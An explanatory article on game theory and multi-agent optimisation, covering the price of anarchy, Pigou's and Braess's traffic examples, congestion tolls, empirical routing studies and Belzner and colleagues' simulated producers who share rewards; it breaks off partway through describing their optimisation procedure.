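# Why agents that each optimise for themselves can do badly together, and what optimising jointly would cost

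## When one agent's best choice depends on what others choose

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its agents can be people, companies, countries or computer programs. Each agent assigns every outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more the agent wants that outcome. Some authors call this number a "reward" or "payoff", or use a "cost" when measuring something unwelcome, such as minutes of delay. A self-interested agent considers only its own utility when it chooses.

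When agents each do the best they can for themselves, they may all end up worse off than under a plan made for the whole group. This matters wherever many parties share something, such as a road, a fish stock or a computer service. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that share one online service with limited capacity. Each assistant serves its user better by sending more requests, but when too many do so, every user has to wait.

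*The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents* (Belzner, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. Two agents, one blue and one yellow, find a blue coin. A coin is worth 2 to an agent of the same colour and 1 to an agent of the other colour. Each agent can reach for the coin or leave it, and if both reach, each has an even chance of getting it. Neither loses anything by reaching, so both reach. Blue then expects 1 (half of 2) and yellow expects 0.5 (half of 1), for a total of 1.5. If only blue reached, it would be certain to get the coin, and the total would be 2.

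Yellow will not hold back for nothing, since its 0.5 would fall to 0. But blue gains 1 from yellow's restraint and could pay for it. If blue hands over 0.75, blue ends with 1.25 instead of 1 and yellow with 0.75 instead of 0.5, so both are strictly better off. Belzner and colleagues use a payment of 1 in their own illustration, which doubles yellow's expectation and leaves blue exactly level. Any payment between 0.5 and 1 benefits both. There is a catch, which is that once yellow has held back, a self-interested blue has no reason to pay, so the bargain needs something to enforce it. (Belzner and colleagues went on to try such payments, and agents that refuse to make them, in simulated markets.)

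### The effect that each agent leaves out

Write a_i for the action of agent i and u_i for its utility, which depends on everybody's actions. Under independent optimisation, each agent i solves its own problem:

choose a_i to maximise u_i(a_1, …, a_n), taking the other agents' actions as given.

Under joint optimisation, one procedure solves a single problem for all of them:

choose a_1, …, a_n together to maximise u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n.

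Joint optimisation also assumes that each agent, in the words of the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, "is told exactly what to do and must do so".

Suppose the actions are amounts that can vary smoothly, such as a speed or a quantity. At the best amount a small change up or down makes no difference to the thing being maximised, so its slope is zero. For the independent agent that gives

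∂u_i/∂a_i = 0,

and for the joint plan

∂u_i/∂a_i + Σ_{j≠i} ∂u_j/∂a_i = 0.

The conditions differ by the sum over the other agents, which is the effect of agent i's choice on everyone else's utility. Economists call this effect an externality. When it is negative, the group's total utility would rise if the agent did a little less than is best for itself, and when it is positive, a little more.

*Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (Dubey, 1983) analyses an abstract game that shows how much that missing term can matter. In a concrete version, Ann and Ben share a square table, one metre on each side, with one lamp on it. Ann can slide the lamp only left and right, and Ben can slide it only forwards and back. Ann wants it 0.2 metres from the left edge and 0.2 from the front, while Ben wants it 0.8 metres from each. Each person's loss is the square of the lamp's distance from their preferred spot.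 Ann sets the distance from the left edge to 0.2 and Ben sets the distance from the front to 0.8, which leaves the lamp 0.6 metres from both preferred spots, for a loss of 0.36 each. If Ann then slides it 10 centimetres towards Ben's preferred position, her loss grows by 0.01 and Ben's falls by 0.11. If Ben also slides it 10 centimetres towards hers, each is 0.10 better off than at the start. The best joint plan puts the lamp in the middle of the table and halves both losses.

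When an agent makes a small concession, its own utility barely falls, because that utility is flat near the agent's best choice. The other agent's utility is usually not flat there, so it gains more than the first agent loses. If each agent makes such a concession, the result is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off. Dubey proved that when payoffs are smooth, a point where every agent has made its individual best choice leaves a Pareto improvement available, unless at least one agent is at a corner of its range, already doing all or nothing. The only other exceptions are special cases that a tiny change to the payoffs would eliminate.

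The single coin falls under that exception because reaching for it is all or nothing. The agents get 1.5 out of a possible 2, but without payments there is no Pareto improvement on the scramble, because whichever agent holds back loses.

### Equilibrium and the price of anarchy

Payments become unnecessary if coins keep appearing. Suppose four appear, two of each colour, and each agent chooses a rule beforehand, either to reach for every coin or to take only coins of its own colour. The table gives the expected rewards, with blue's first.

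| | Yellow takes only yellow coins | Yellow reaches for all |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue takes only blue coins** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| **Blue reaches for all** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

If both agents collect only coins of their own colour, each gets two coins worth 2 apiece, for a total of 4. If both go for every coin, each expects 1 from each coin of its own colour and 0.5 from each of the others, for a total of 3. If only one goes for every coin, it expects 5 and the other expects 2.

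This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever yellow does, blue gets 1 more by reaching for everything, and the same holds for yellow. So both reach, and both end with 3 when they could have had 4. The outcome 3, 3 is a Nash equilibrium. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) describes this as a combination of choices, one for each agent, that no agent has an incentive to abandon alone. The choices may be randomised, such as tossing a coin to decide. Moving from 3, 3 to 4, 4 is a Pareto improvement, but neither agent can achieve it alone, and an agent that tried would drop to 2.

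Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the price of anarchy to measure the loss from a lack of coordination, as distinct from a lack of information or computing power. It compares the worst Nash equilibrium with the best joint plan. For the four coins, those totals are 6 and 8, so the price of anarchy is 8/6, or about 1.33. With the more usual textbook rewards, which *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* gives as 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agents end with 1 each instead of 3, and the price of anarchy is 3. Both games have the same incentive structure, so knowing that a situation is a prisoner's dilemma is little help in estimating how much the agents lose by not coordinating.

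The price of anarchy is also a pessimistic measure, because mathematicians often compute it for a whole class of games by finding the worst game in the class. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) argues that, in games where agents share congested resources, these worst cases require finely tuned costs and should seldom arise.

The dilemma extends to any number of agents. In a public goods game that Willis and colleagues set for language models, each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a pot, which is doubled and divided equally among all the players. With 4 players, a contributor gets back half of its unit, and the other three share 1.5 units, which a selfish contributor has no reason to count. With 64 players, a contributor gets back one thirty-second of its unit. Each player ends up with 2 units if everybody contributes and 1 if nobody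 does, so the price of anarchy is 2 at either size, even though a contributor gets back much less in the larger group.

### Where the loss comes from

In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is bad even though neither agent has made a mistake. More skill or better forecasts would only bring them to 3, 3 sooner. To do better, they need a binding agreement or different payoffs, for example through payments or fines.

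A group can also do badly when a good equilibrium exists but the agents don't reach it. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou describe two agents who each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links, where the delay on a link equals the traffic on it. If the agents use different links, each waits 1 and neither wants to switch. Choosing by coin toss is also an equilibrium, because when the other agent is equally likely to be on either link, both links have the same expected delay. But half the time the agents pick the same link and wait 2, so the average wait is 1.5 and the price of anarchy is 3/2. Theorists distinguish this kind of coordination failure from the prisoner's dilemma with the price of stability, which uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. For the two links the price of stability is 1, meaning no loss. For the four coins it is 1.33, the same as the price of anarchy,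 because there is only one equilibrium.

Agents often coordinate by following a convention, but this can fail when they follow different ones. An experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) paired two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, as drivers who had to clear the way for an emergency vehicle. The experimenters had trained one copy on a US convention of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the experimenters chose conflicting conventions on purpose, the failure rate doesn't predict what would happen in real traffic. The experiment does show that two drivers can fail together even when either convention would have worked if both had followed it.

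Some groups never settle. In matching pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser wishes to switch, so only randomised choices form an equilibrium. One player's gain is the other's loss, so switching doesn't change their combined payoff. With the two links, however, switching can keep both agents worse off than they need to be. If both start on the same link and revise their choices at the same moment, each sees the other link empty and moves to it, so they collide again every round. Each then waits 2 per round, when splitting across the links would reduce the wait to 1. Belzner and colleagues call this kind of problem non-stationary, because each agent's best choice keeps changing as the others optimise too.

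In *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, Wiese and Heinrich (2021) calculated how many games always settle into an equilibrium when payoffs are random and players take turns switching to their best reply to what the others are doing. With two players and two actions each, 75% of games always lead to a single equilibrium, 12.5% always lead to one of several, and in the remaining 12.5% play can cycle. With ten actions each, the shares are about 19%, 20% and 61%. As the number of players or actions grows, the share of games that always settle falls towards zero.

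Real payoffs are not random, so the percentages are only a limited guide to real systems. Wiese and Heinrich cite earlier results suggesting that when players' payoffs tend to rise and fall together, a game is overwhelmingly likely to have several equilibria and to settle on one of them. Still, a small example that settles is poor evidence that a large system will.

### When everyone wants the same thing

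If all the agents' utilities rise and fall together, there is no conflict, because an agent that improves its own outcome also improves everyone else's. The best joint plan is then always an equilibrium, since no agent can gain by leaving it. At the opposite extreme, one agent's gain is always another's equal loss, so the total is fixed and joint optimisation cannot increase it. Most situations lie between these extremes.

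Agents that share a goal can still fail to reach it. The standard example is the climbing game, which *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) traces to Claus and Boutilier in 1998. Two agents each pick A, B or C, and both receive the payoff shown in the table.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
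| **Agent 1: B** | -30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 11 | -30 | 0 |

The best entry is 11, which requires agent 1 to choose C and agent 2 to choose A. Agents that start by experimenting are unlikely to find it, because each judges an action by its average result. Against a partner who picks at random, agent 1 averages about -6.3 with C and 3.7 with A, while agent 2 averages about -6.3 with A and 1.7 with C. So agent 1 leans towards A and agent 2 towards C, which gives both 5. Agent 2 can then raise this to 6 by switching to B, and agent 1 can raise it to 7 by doing the same. They stay there, because reaching 11 requires both to change at once, and if either makes its half of the move alone, both get -30.

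Experiments with learning programs support this. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports 50 runs of each of two methods on a version of the game. In one, each agent learned to judge only its own actions. In the other, the agents trained with a central critic, which evaluated all their actions together, but each agent still chose its own. Both methods converged on a solution worse than the best available. Evaluating actions jointly is evidently not enough if the agents still choose separately. Researchers still use the game to test new methods, most recently in *QSIM* (2026).

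Agents that can talk can coordinate simply by having one announce what it will do and the other respond. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that if their preferences are identical, the announcer has no reason to lie and the follower has no reason to deviate. In the climbing game, agent 1 can just say "C". Such an announcement doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that promises restraint still gains by breaking its word.

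### Worse by what measure

Saying that "2 is better than 1.5" assumes that one agent's utility can be added to another's. Utilities that only rank outcomes have no natural unit, so tripling all of yellow's would describe exactly the same preferences. The blue coin would then be worth 3 to yellow and 2 to blue, and the total would be highest if yellow got it. Willis and colleagues explicitly use total reward as a utilitarian measure of social welfare. Payoffs measured in the same unit, such as minutes, tonnes or money, can at least be added directly, but adding up different people's satisfaction is much harder to defend.

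The plan with the highest total can also leave identical agents with unequal payoffs. In another of Willis and colleagues' games, a disaster strikes unless at least half the players give up one unit each, and everyone receives 2 if they avert it. With four players, the total is highest when exactly two contribute. Those two end with 2 each and the others with 3 each, for a total of 10, compared with 8 if all four contribute.

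A Pareto comparison compares each agent's result under one plan with that same agent's result under the other. It doesn't add utilities across agents, so rescaling yellow's utilities doesn't change the comparison. However, it can't rank many plans, as with the single coin, where yellow's restraint raises the total but hurts yellow. Finding that independent choices left everybody worse off is therefore stronger than finding that they lowered a total, and the two are easily confused.

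### What a joint plan demands

If each of n agents has k possible actions, there are k^n combinations. Ten agents with ten actions each have 10 billion, which a computer checking a million combinations a second would get through in under three hours. With twenty agents, it would need about three million years. If the twenty agents optimise independently instead, each compares only its own ten actions, given what the others are doing, for a total of 200 comparisons a round.

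The same growth makes learning harder as well as searching. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports an experiment in which a single neural network that had to learn a value for every combination failed to do so in the training time available, while networks that broke the problem into smaller parts at least ranked the second-best actions correctly. A blind search has to try all k^n combinations, but many problems have a structure that makes a blind search unnecessary. For example, nobody needs to try every position on Ann and Ben's table to see that the lamp belongs in the middle.

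Even with such shortcuts, whoever computes the joint plan needs every agent's utility function, whereas an independent optimiser needs only its own. Belzner and colleagues treat joint optimisation as infeasible when privacy or security concerns stop agents from revealing their preferences. Agents that are willing to report their preferences may still lie. Suppose a coordinator decides for both agents, awarding the blue coin to whoever values it more and allowing no payments. If yellow is honest, it gets nothing. If yellow claims that the coin is worth 3 to it, yellow gets the coin and a true reward of 1, while blue gets nothing. The total is then 1, less than the 1.5 they would have expected from grabbing.

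## Drivers choosing their own routes

Road traffic is one of the most studied cases of independent optimisation. Each driver picks a route to shorten their own trip, and each extra car slows the others down. Every driver's result is measured in travel time, so the group's result is the total time that all the drivers spend on the road.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case in 1920. In one numerical version, 1,000 drivers travel between two towns by either a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes 1 minute. The narrow road takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it, so it takes almost no time when nearly empty and 1 minute when everyone uses it.

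The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so all 1,000 drivers take it. Each spends 1 minute, for a total of 1,000. If only x of them took the narrow road, the total would be

x²/1000 + (1000 − x),

which is lowest at x = 500. In that plan 500 drivers spend half a minute and 500 spend a full minute, for a total of 750. The price of anarchy is 1000/750, or 4/3.

The best plan makes nobody worse off, since half the drivers save half a minute and the rest still take 1 minute. But drivers who choose their own routes won't keep to it, because a driver on the wide road can save about half a minute by switching to the narrow one. The switch delays each of the 500 drivers already there by a thousandth of a minute, or half a minute in total, but the driver who switches doesn't count that delay. Each later switch saves the driver less and delays the others more. Once everyone has moved to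 the narrow road, it is as slow as the wide one.

### Braess's extra road

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can lengthen every trip. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through town A or through town B. The road from Start to A takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. On the other route, the road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to End takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

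The city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to go from Start to A to B to End needs only about 40 minutes, so others follow. Even when all 4,000 drivers take this route, each of the two crowded roads takes 40 minutes, which is still less than the 45 minutes on either of the other roads. Nobody has a reason to go back to the old routes, and every trip now takes 80 minutes.

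| | Drivers using the link | Trip without the link | Trip with the link | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No link** | 0 | 65 min | none | 65 min |
| **Link open, drivers choose** | 4,000 | 85 min (nobody takes it) | 80 min | 80 min |
| **Link open, best joint plan** | 500 | 67.5 min | 45 min | 64.7 min |

The link is slightly useful if only 500 drivers take it, but when drivers choose for themselves, they would all be better off if the city closed it. A new road can make everyone worse off even when using it has a cost of its own. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) gives an example with six travellers in which such a road raises each traveller's cost from 83 to 92.

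*How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) cites a 2006 proof that Braess's paradox cannot occur in a network with one origin and one destination if the network can be built by joining roads end to end and side by side. Braess's own network can't be built this way, because the link cuts across from one route to the other.

### Why route choices settle

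Wiese and Heinrich found that in many games with random payoffs, the players cycle through the same choices forever. Drivers choosing routes don't get stuck in such cycles, as long as they switch one at a time. The economist Robert Rosenthal explained why in 1973.

Let t_e(x) be the time that road e takes when x drivers use it. Imagine the drivers on each road joining it one after another, and note the travel time as each one joins. Then add up these times over all the roads:

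Φ = Σ_e [t_e(1) + t_e(2) + … + t_e(x_e)].

When a driver leaves a road that has x_e drivers on it, Φ falls by t_e(x_e), the time the driver was spending there. When the driver joins another road, Φ rises by the time the driver will spend on it. So the change in Φ equals the change in that driver's travel time, and every switch that shortens a trip lowers Φ. The drivers can be spread over the roads in only finitely many ways, so the switching must stop. It stops when nobody can shorten their trip by switching alone, which is a Nash equilibrium.

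Φ differs from total travel time because it leaves out how much each newcomer slows the drivers already on the road. In Pigou's example, moving from the best plan to the equilibrium lowers Φ from about 625 to about 500 but raises total travel time from 750 to 1,000. The argument doesn't cover drivers who all switch at the same moment, like the two agents that kept colliding on identical links.

### The 4/3 limit

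The computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that no road network can do worse than Pigou's if delays rise in a straight line with traffic. The result holds for any number of roads, origins and destinations. They treated traffic as a continuous flow, so a single car has no noticeable effect on speeds.

Let x_e be the traffic on road e at equilibrium and y_e the traffic there under the best joint plan. Road e takes t_e(x) = b_e + s_e·x minutes when it carries traffic x, where b_e, s_e ≥ 0. Total travel time is C = Σ x_e·t_e(x_e) at equilibrium and OPT = Σ y_e·t_e(y_e) under the best joint plan. A short version of the proof has four steps.

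1. Freeze every road's travel time at its equilibrium value. Every driver is already on a fastest route at those times, so moving the drivers to the best plan's routes can't lower the total while the times stay frozen. Hence C ≤ Σ y_e·t_e(x_e).
2. Now let the times adjust to the new traffic. Since t_e(x_e) = t_e(y_e) + s_e·(x_e − y_e), the first step becomes C ≤ OPT + Σ s_e·y_e·(x_e − y_e).
3. For any two numbers, y(x − y) ≤ x²/4, because the difference between the two sides is the square (x/2 − y)². The last sum is therefore at most a quarter of Σ s_e·x_e². That in turn is at most C/4, because s_e·x_e² is only the part of road e's total time that comes from congestion.
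4. So C ≤ OPT + C/4, which rearranges to C ≤ (4/3)·OPT.

Pigou's two roads reach this limit. Braess's network has a ratio of 80/64.7, or about 1.24. The limit depends on the assumption that traffic is continuous. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (Benita, Bilò and colleagues, 2020) cites a limit of 5/2 when each driver is a noticeable part of the traffic.

### Steeper delays

Traffic on real roads slows only a little until the road is nearly full, and then it slows a lot. Traffic engineers commonly use a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic volume.

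To see what steeper curves do, let Pigou's narrow road take (x/1000)^d minutes. Everyone still takes it, for a total of 1,000 minutes, because it is still never slower than the wide road. But the best plan improves as d grows, since taking a few drivers off the road now speeds it up a great deal. The price of anarchy becomes

1 / (1 − d·(d+1)^(−(d+1)/d)).

Cheng and Jiang show that the same expression is the limit on the ratio for every network whose delays are polynomials of degree d with no negative coefficients. The limit is about 1.63 for squared delays, 1.90 for cubic delays and 2.15 for fourth-power delays. The first two match the exact values in the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025). With d = 100, the best plan sends about 45 drivers to the wide road, and the other 955 arrive in about half a second. The ratio is then about 18, and it keeps growing with d,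 so no limit covers all delay curves.

Roughgarden and Tardos also found a comparison that holds however steep the curves are. Drivers who choose for themselves never spend more total time than the best plan would need for twice as many drivers on the same roads. The proof again freezes travel times at their equilibrium values. At those times no route is faster than the ones that drivers already use, so carrying twice the traffic takes at least 2C. Divide the roads into two groups:

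- Where the doubled plan has at least as much traffic as the equilibrium, the frozen times are no longer than the plan's real ones. The frozen total on these roads is at most the plan's real total.
- Where the doubled plan has less traffic than the equilibrium, the frozen total is less than the equilibrium drivers spend there. On all such roads together it comes to at most C.

So 2C is at most C plus the doubled plan's total, and the doubled plan must therefore take at least C. With d = 100, the 1,000 self-interested drivers spend 1,000 minutes in total, and the best plan for 2,000 drivers takes about 1,055. These are totals, so the average driver in the larger group may still spend only about half as long on the road.

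### Estimates from real cities

The worst-case ratio over all networks is a poor guide to the ratio in any particular city. To estimate a city's ratio, researchers have to compute the total travel time under the jointly optimal routing plan, because drivers have never followed that plan.

Xu, Sun and colleagues computed both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio for three Californian counties in *The Loss of Efficiency Caused by Agents' Uncoordinated Routing in Transport Networks* (2014). They turned US census records of where people live and work into morning car trips, and applied the Bureau of Public Roads formula to the road map. The ratio was 1.041 for San Francisco. It peaked at 1.043 for Santa Clara and 1.033 for Alameda, both at 80% of the actual traffic. The best plan would change traffic substantially on only 5 to 10% of road segments, mostly by moving cars from a few overused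 highways to nearby main streets.

In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) found a much larger loss on the highways around Boston. They had average speeds on more than 13,000 road segments for every minute of 2012. They used these to infer traffic volumes, assumed that the volumes were an equilibrium, and worked backwards to the delay curves and trips that would produce them. For evening peaks in April 2012, the ratio averaged about 1.5 on each of three networks of different sizes. On one network, daily values ranged from close to 1 to more than 2.2.

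A ratio of 1.5 would mean that a third of all driving time came from uncoordinated route choice. That is hard to reconcile with *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (Çolak, Lima and González, 2016), which used mobile phone records to estimate morning trips in Boston, the San Francisco Bay Area, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto. It attributed 15 to 30% of the time lost in congestion to selfish routing, an average of 2.1 minutes per commuter in Lisbon and 2.6 in Rio. Even if congestion made up half of every trip, selfish routing would account for at most 15% of driving time, and the ratio would be below 1.2.

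The two teams studied different hours and different roads. Zhang and colleagues left out ordinary streets. They also warn that their conversion of speeds into volumes has limited accuracy, so some of the wide variation between days may come from errors in the estimates.

Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, studied actual trips by thousands of students in Singapore, who carried sensors that recorded their position every 13 seconds. They compared the students' journeys to school with the best routes that Google's directions service offered in heavy and in light traffic. They put the price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22 overall, and between 1.40 and 1.94 for students who went by car. The lower figure in each range assumes that the best joint plan would be at least as fast as Google's heavy-traffic estimate.

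The same team avoided that assumption in *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), which compares the trips of 15,875 students only with travel times in free-flowing conditions. No joint plan can produce faster trips than those, so the resulting ratio is an upper limit on the price of anarchy. The ratio was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars.

These ratios also include time that people lost through their own poor choices. Of the students who always used the same mode of transport, about 94% took the same route every day, which suggests that traffic had settled. The team also compared students who lived near each other and left for the same school at about the same time by the same mode. Excluding the fastest in each group, the median student took 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest. The average trip took about 29 minutes. Better information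 could remove some of that loss without any joint plan.

*The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* describes a modelling study of traffic around the 2016 Rio Olympics that had a similar result. Drivers who kept to their usual routes had trips up to 7% longer than under either selfish routing or routing for the common good. The benefit of routing for the common good over selfish routing was unclear.

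### Whether the loss is small

Apart from the Boston highway study, these estimates suggest that better routing would save a modest share of driving time. There are also theoretical reasons to expect losses well below the worst case. In Pigou's example, the wide road is infinitely slower than the narrow one when both are empty, and few people consider such a detour. Benita and colleagues found in the Singapore data that almost 80% of commuters kept to routes less than twice as long as the shortest one in free-flowing traffic. If every driver does so, the worst case for fourth-power delays falls from 2.15 to 1.70, or to 1.37 if the routes also share no junctions.

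The ratio also depends on the amount of traffic. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) calculates it for a standard model of the roads of Sioux Falls, a small American city. The ratio is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, rises above 1 at medium volumes, and then falls back towards 1. This is because drivers hardly slow each other on nearly empty roads, and rerouting them doesn't help once every route is full. But the same paper constructs a three-road network whose ratio stays above 1 at every volume, so not all networks follow this pattern.

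One reply is that a small share of a very large total is still a lot of time. Xu and colleagues calculated that San Francisco's 4% came to 1,073 hours in one hour of the morning rush.

Monnot and colleagues object to the ratio because it takes the number of cars as given. Suppose 10,000 drivers use Pigou's roads instead of 1,000. Of these, 1,000 take the narrow road, the other 9,000 take the wide one, and everyone spends 1 minute. The best plan would save only 250 minutes out of 10,000, for a ratio of about 1.03. By that measure the roads work almost perfectly, even though the narrow road is no longer faster. Rerouting can't fix this, but persuading some people not to drive could. The team therefore compared actual trip times with those on free-flowing roads, and found that car trips in Singapore took nearly twice as long.

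### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

A toll can bring about the best plan without anyone telling drivers where to go. When x drivers use a road, their total time is x·t(x), and one more driver adds

t(x) + x·t′(x),

where t′(x) is the extra delay that one more car causes to each driver on the road. The first term is the new driver's own trip. The second is the delay imposed on everybody else, and the toll is set equal to it. A driver who minimises time plus toll is then minimising the full effect on the group. Rosenthal's argument still applies, but in the continuous version of Φ the entries now add up to the total travel time, so drivers who switch in their own interest bring that total down to its minimum.

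In Pigou's example, the toll on the narrow road is worth x/1000 minutes. With 500 drivers on it, each spends half a minute driving and pays a toll worth another half minute. The total equals the one minute the wide road takes, so nobody wants to switch.

Whoever sets the toll must know how much traffic each road carries and how steeply its delay rises with traffic. This is enough for a toll that changes with the traffic, so drivers don't have to reveal where they are going. A toll fixed in advance is harder to set, because the designer must first compute the best plan, which requires the number of trips between every origin and destination. For their largest Boston network, Zhang and colleagues had to estimate 1,122 such numbers. The whole calculation took about 10 hours of computing time, even after they simplified it by considering only the fastest route for each pair.

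The designer also has to convert minutes into money. The same charge deters someone on a low income more than someone on a high one, and total minutes don't reflect this. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) simulated 14,178 trips in Zurich under tolls charged by the kilometre. As the toll rose, the measured inefficiency tended to increase at first and fell only later. The toll at which inefficiency peaked depended on how the researchers compared the utilities of different groups of users. A toll that doesn't match the delay each driver causes can evidently do harm.

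Tolls are one way to make agents' own interests serve the group. Wolpert and Tumer take this further in simulated data networks, where software agents route packets of data and a designer can choose their goals freely. When each agent took its own lowest-cost path, routing costs were up to 32% higher than when the agents had goals designed around the whole network. Wolpert and Tumer prefer designing agents' goals to using a central manager, which they consider brittle and hard to scale. For driverless cars, *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) proposes creating incentives without money by altering the timestamps that junctions use to schedule crossings.

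### Why drivers may resist

Even a correct toll can leave every driver worse off until the authorities return the money. In Braess's network with the link open, the correct toll on each of the two crowded roads is worth 22.5 minutes. A driver who avoids the link spends 67.5 minutes and pays one toll, and a driver who uses it spends 45 minutes and pays two. Either way, the total is equivalent to 90 minutes, compared with 80 without tolls. The tolls raise the equivalent of about 25.3 minutes per driver. If the authorities share that out equally, everyone's total falls to about 64.7 minutes. Drivers who doubt they will get the money back have good reason to object.

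Assigning routes directly avoids the payments but treats drivers unequally. The best plan for Braess's network gives 500 people a trip of 45 minutes and 3,500 people a trip of 67.5 minutes. Both are shorter than the 80 minutes everyone would spend if they chose for themselves. But the 3,500 can see a much faster route that they aren't supposed to use, and their trips would be 2.5 minutes shorter if the city closed the link.

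In real cities, the best plan would leave some drivers worse off. Çolak and colleagues found that more drivers would gain from it than lose, so those who gain could in principle compensate those who lose. They think drivers don't reach the best plan by themselves mainly because they are unwilling to give up time.

Drivers may not have to give up much, however. Çolak and colleagues also modelled drivers who consider some fraction of the delay they cause others when choosing a route. In a small example with 100 drivers, considering a tenth of that delay achieved almost 40% of the possible saving, and considering half achieved the full saving. In the five cities, too, a modest concern for others brought a large part of the benefit.

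A navigation app could make use of drivers' tolerance for slightly slower routes. Cheng and Jiang imagine ten copies of Pigou's two roads, one after another. If everyone takes the narrow road each time, the journey takes 10 minutes. Suppose the app sends each driver down the wide road once and spreads these detours evenly over the ten stages. Each narrow road then carries 90% of the drivers and takes 0.9 minutes, so everyone arrives in 9.1 minutes, a saving of 9%. A driver who ignored the app and took only narrow roads would arrive in 9 minutes, so following the app makes the journey only about 1% longer.

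When delays rise linearly with traffic, this example achieves the largest saving possible for that level of tolerance. On a single pair of roads, the same tolerance would save only about 1%. Cheng and Jiang also show that in some networks, drivers who accept slightly slower routes can raise the total delay above its equilibrium level by a similar margin.

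## Simulated producers selling into one market

A road toll needs an authority to measure traffic and collect money. In 2018 experiments, Belzner and colleagues tested a remedy without such an authority, in which self-interested software agents could give part of their rewards to one another. The agents were producers in two simulated markets, where each agent's output lowered the price for all.

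### How much to produce

In the simpler market, each of 10, 50 or 100 agents picks an output a_i between 0.1 and 4. Its reward is

r_i = a_i / S^ξ,

where S is the total output of all the agents and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a number between 2 and 4. The factor 1/S^ξ acts as a price that falls steeply as total output grows. Production costs nothing.

Belzner and colleagues say only that the equilibrium generally differs from the best joint plan, but the size of the gap follows from their formula. If agent i raises its output slightly, its reward changes at the rate

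∂r_i/∂a_i = (1 − ξ·a_i/S) / S^ξ.

This is positive as long as the agent supplies less than 1/ξ of total output. An agent would therefore produce less than 4 only if it supplied at least a quarter of the total. Every other agent would then supply at least a quarter too, either for the same reason or because it was producing 4. Ten agents can't each supply a quarter, so at equilibrium they all produce 4.

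The group earns S/S^ξ = S^(1−ξ) in total, which falls as S rises, so the best joint plan is for every agent to stay at 0.1. With ten agents, S is 40 at equilibrium and 1 under this plan. The plan therefore earns the group 40^(ξ−1) times as much, which is 40 times at ξ = 2 and 64,000 times at ξ = 4. At ξ = 2, each agent earns 0.1 under the plan and 0.0025 at equilibrium. These ratios are the same with 50 or 100 agents.

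The ratio of 40 is also far above the 4/3 limit for roads with linear delays, but it is no guide to real markets because it is the largest permitted output divided by the smallest, a range that Belzner and colleagues call arbitrary. The total also counts only the sellers. A cartel would choose the same plan, with every seller holding output down at the buyers' expense.

A coordinator could plan this market easily, because producing as little as possible is best for every ξ in the range. The second market, which Belzner and colleagues call logistic, is harder to plan. Each agent turns energy into goods along its own S-shaped curve, and the price falls from nearly 1 towards 0 along another such curve as total production grows. Suppose there are ten agents and every curve has a steepness of 2 and a midpoint of 2, the middle of the range used in the experiments. According to the formulas, the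 agents can together earn at most about 1.10, by producing about 1.6 units in total. If they optimise independently, they produce about 5 units and earn about 0.012 in total. When the agents' curves differ, a coordinator that sets everyone's energy use needs two private numbers from each agent.

### Optimising with shares

Belzner and colleagues let each agent choose a share s_i along with its output. The share is an amount of reward that the agent gives away, and the other agents divide it equally. With n agents, the utility of agent i is

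u_i = r_i − s_i + (sum of the other agents' shares)/(n − 1).

Sharing only moves reward between agents, so their utilities still add up to the total reward. The agents search for good choices by cross-entropy optimisation, which draws random candidates and shifts towards the best of them. Each round has five steps.

1. Each agent draws 100 pairs of an output and a share from two bell curves, which start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It replaces negative shares with zero.
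2. It broadcasts its 100 pairs to all the other agents.
3. It combines everyone's lists into joint choices and works out its own utility for each. It doesn't know the others' reward functions.
4. It keeps the quarter of its pairs that gave it the highest utility.
5. It moves the mean and standard deviation of each bell curve halfway towards those of the pairs it kept. The standard deviation can't fall below 0.2, so the agent never stops experimenting.

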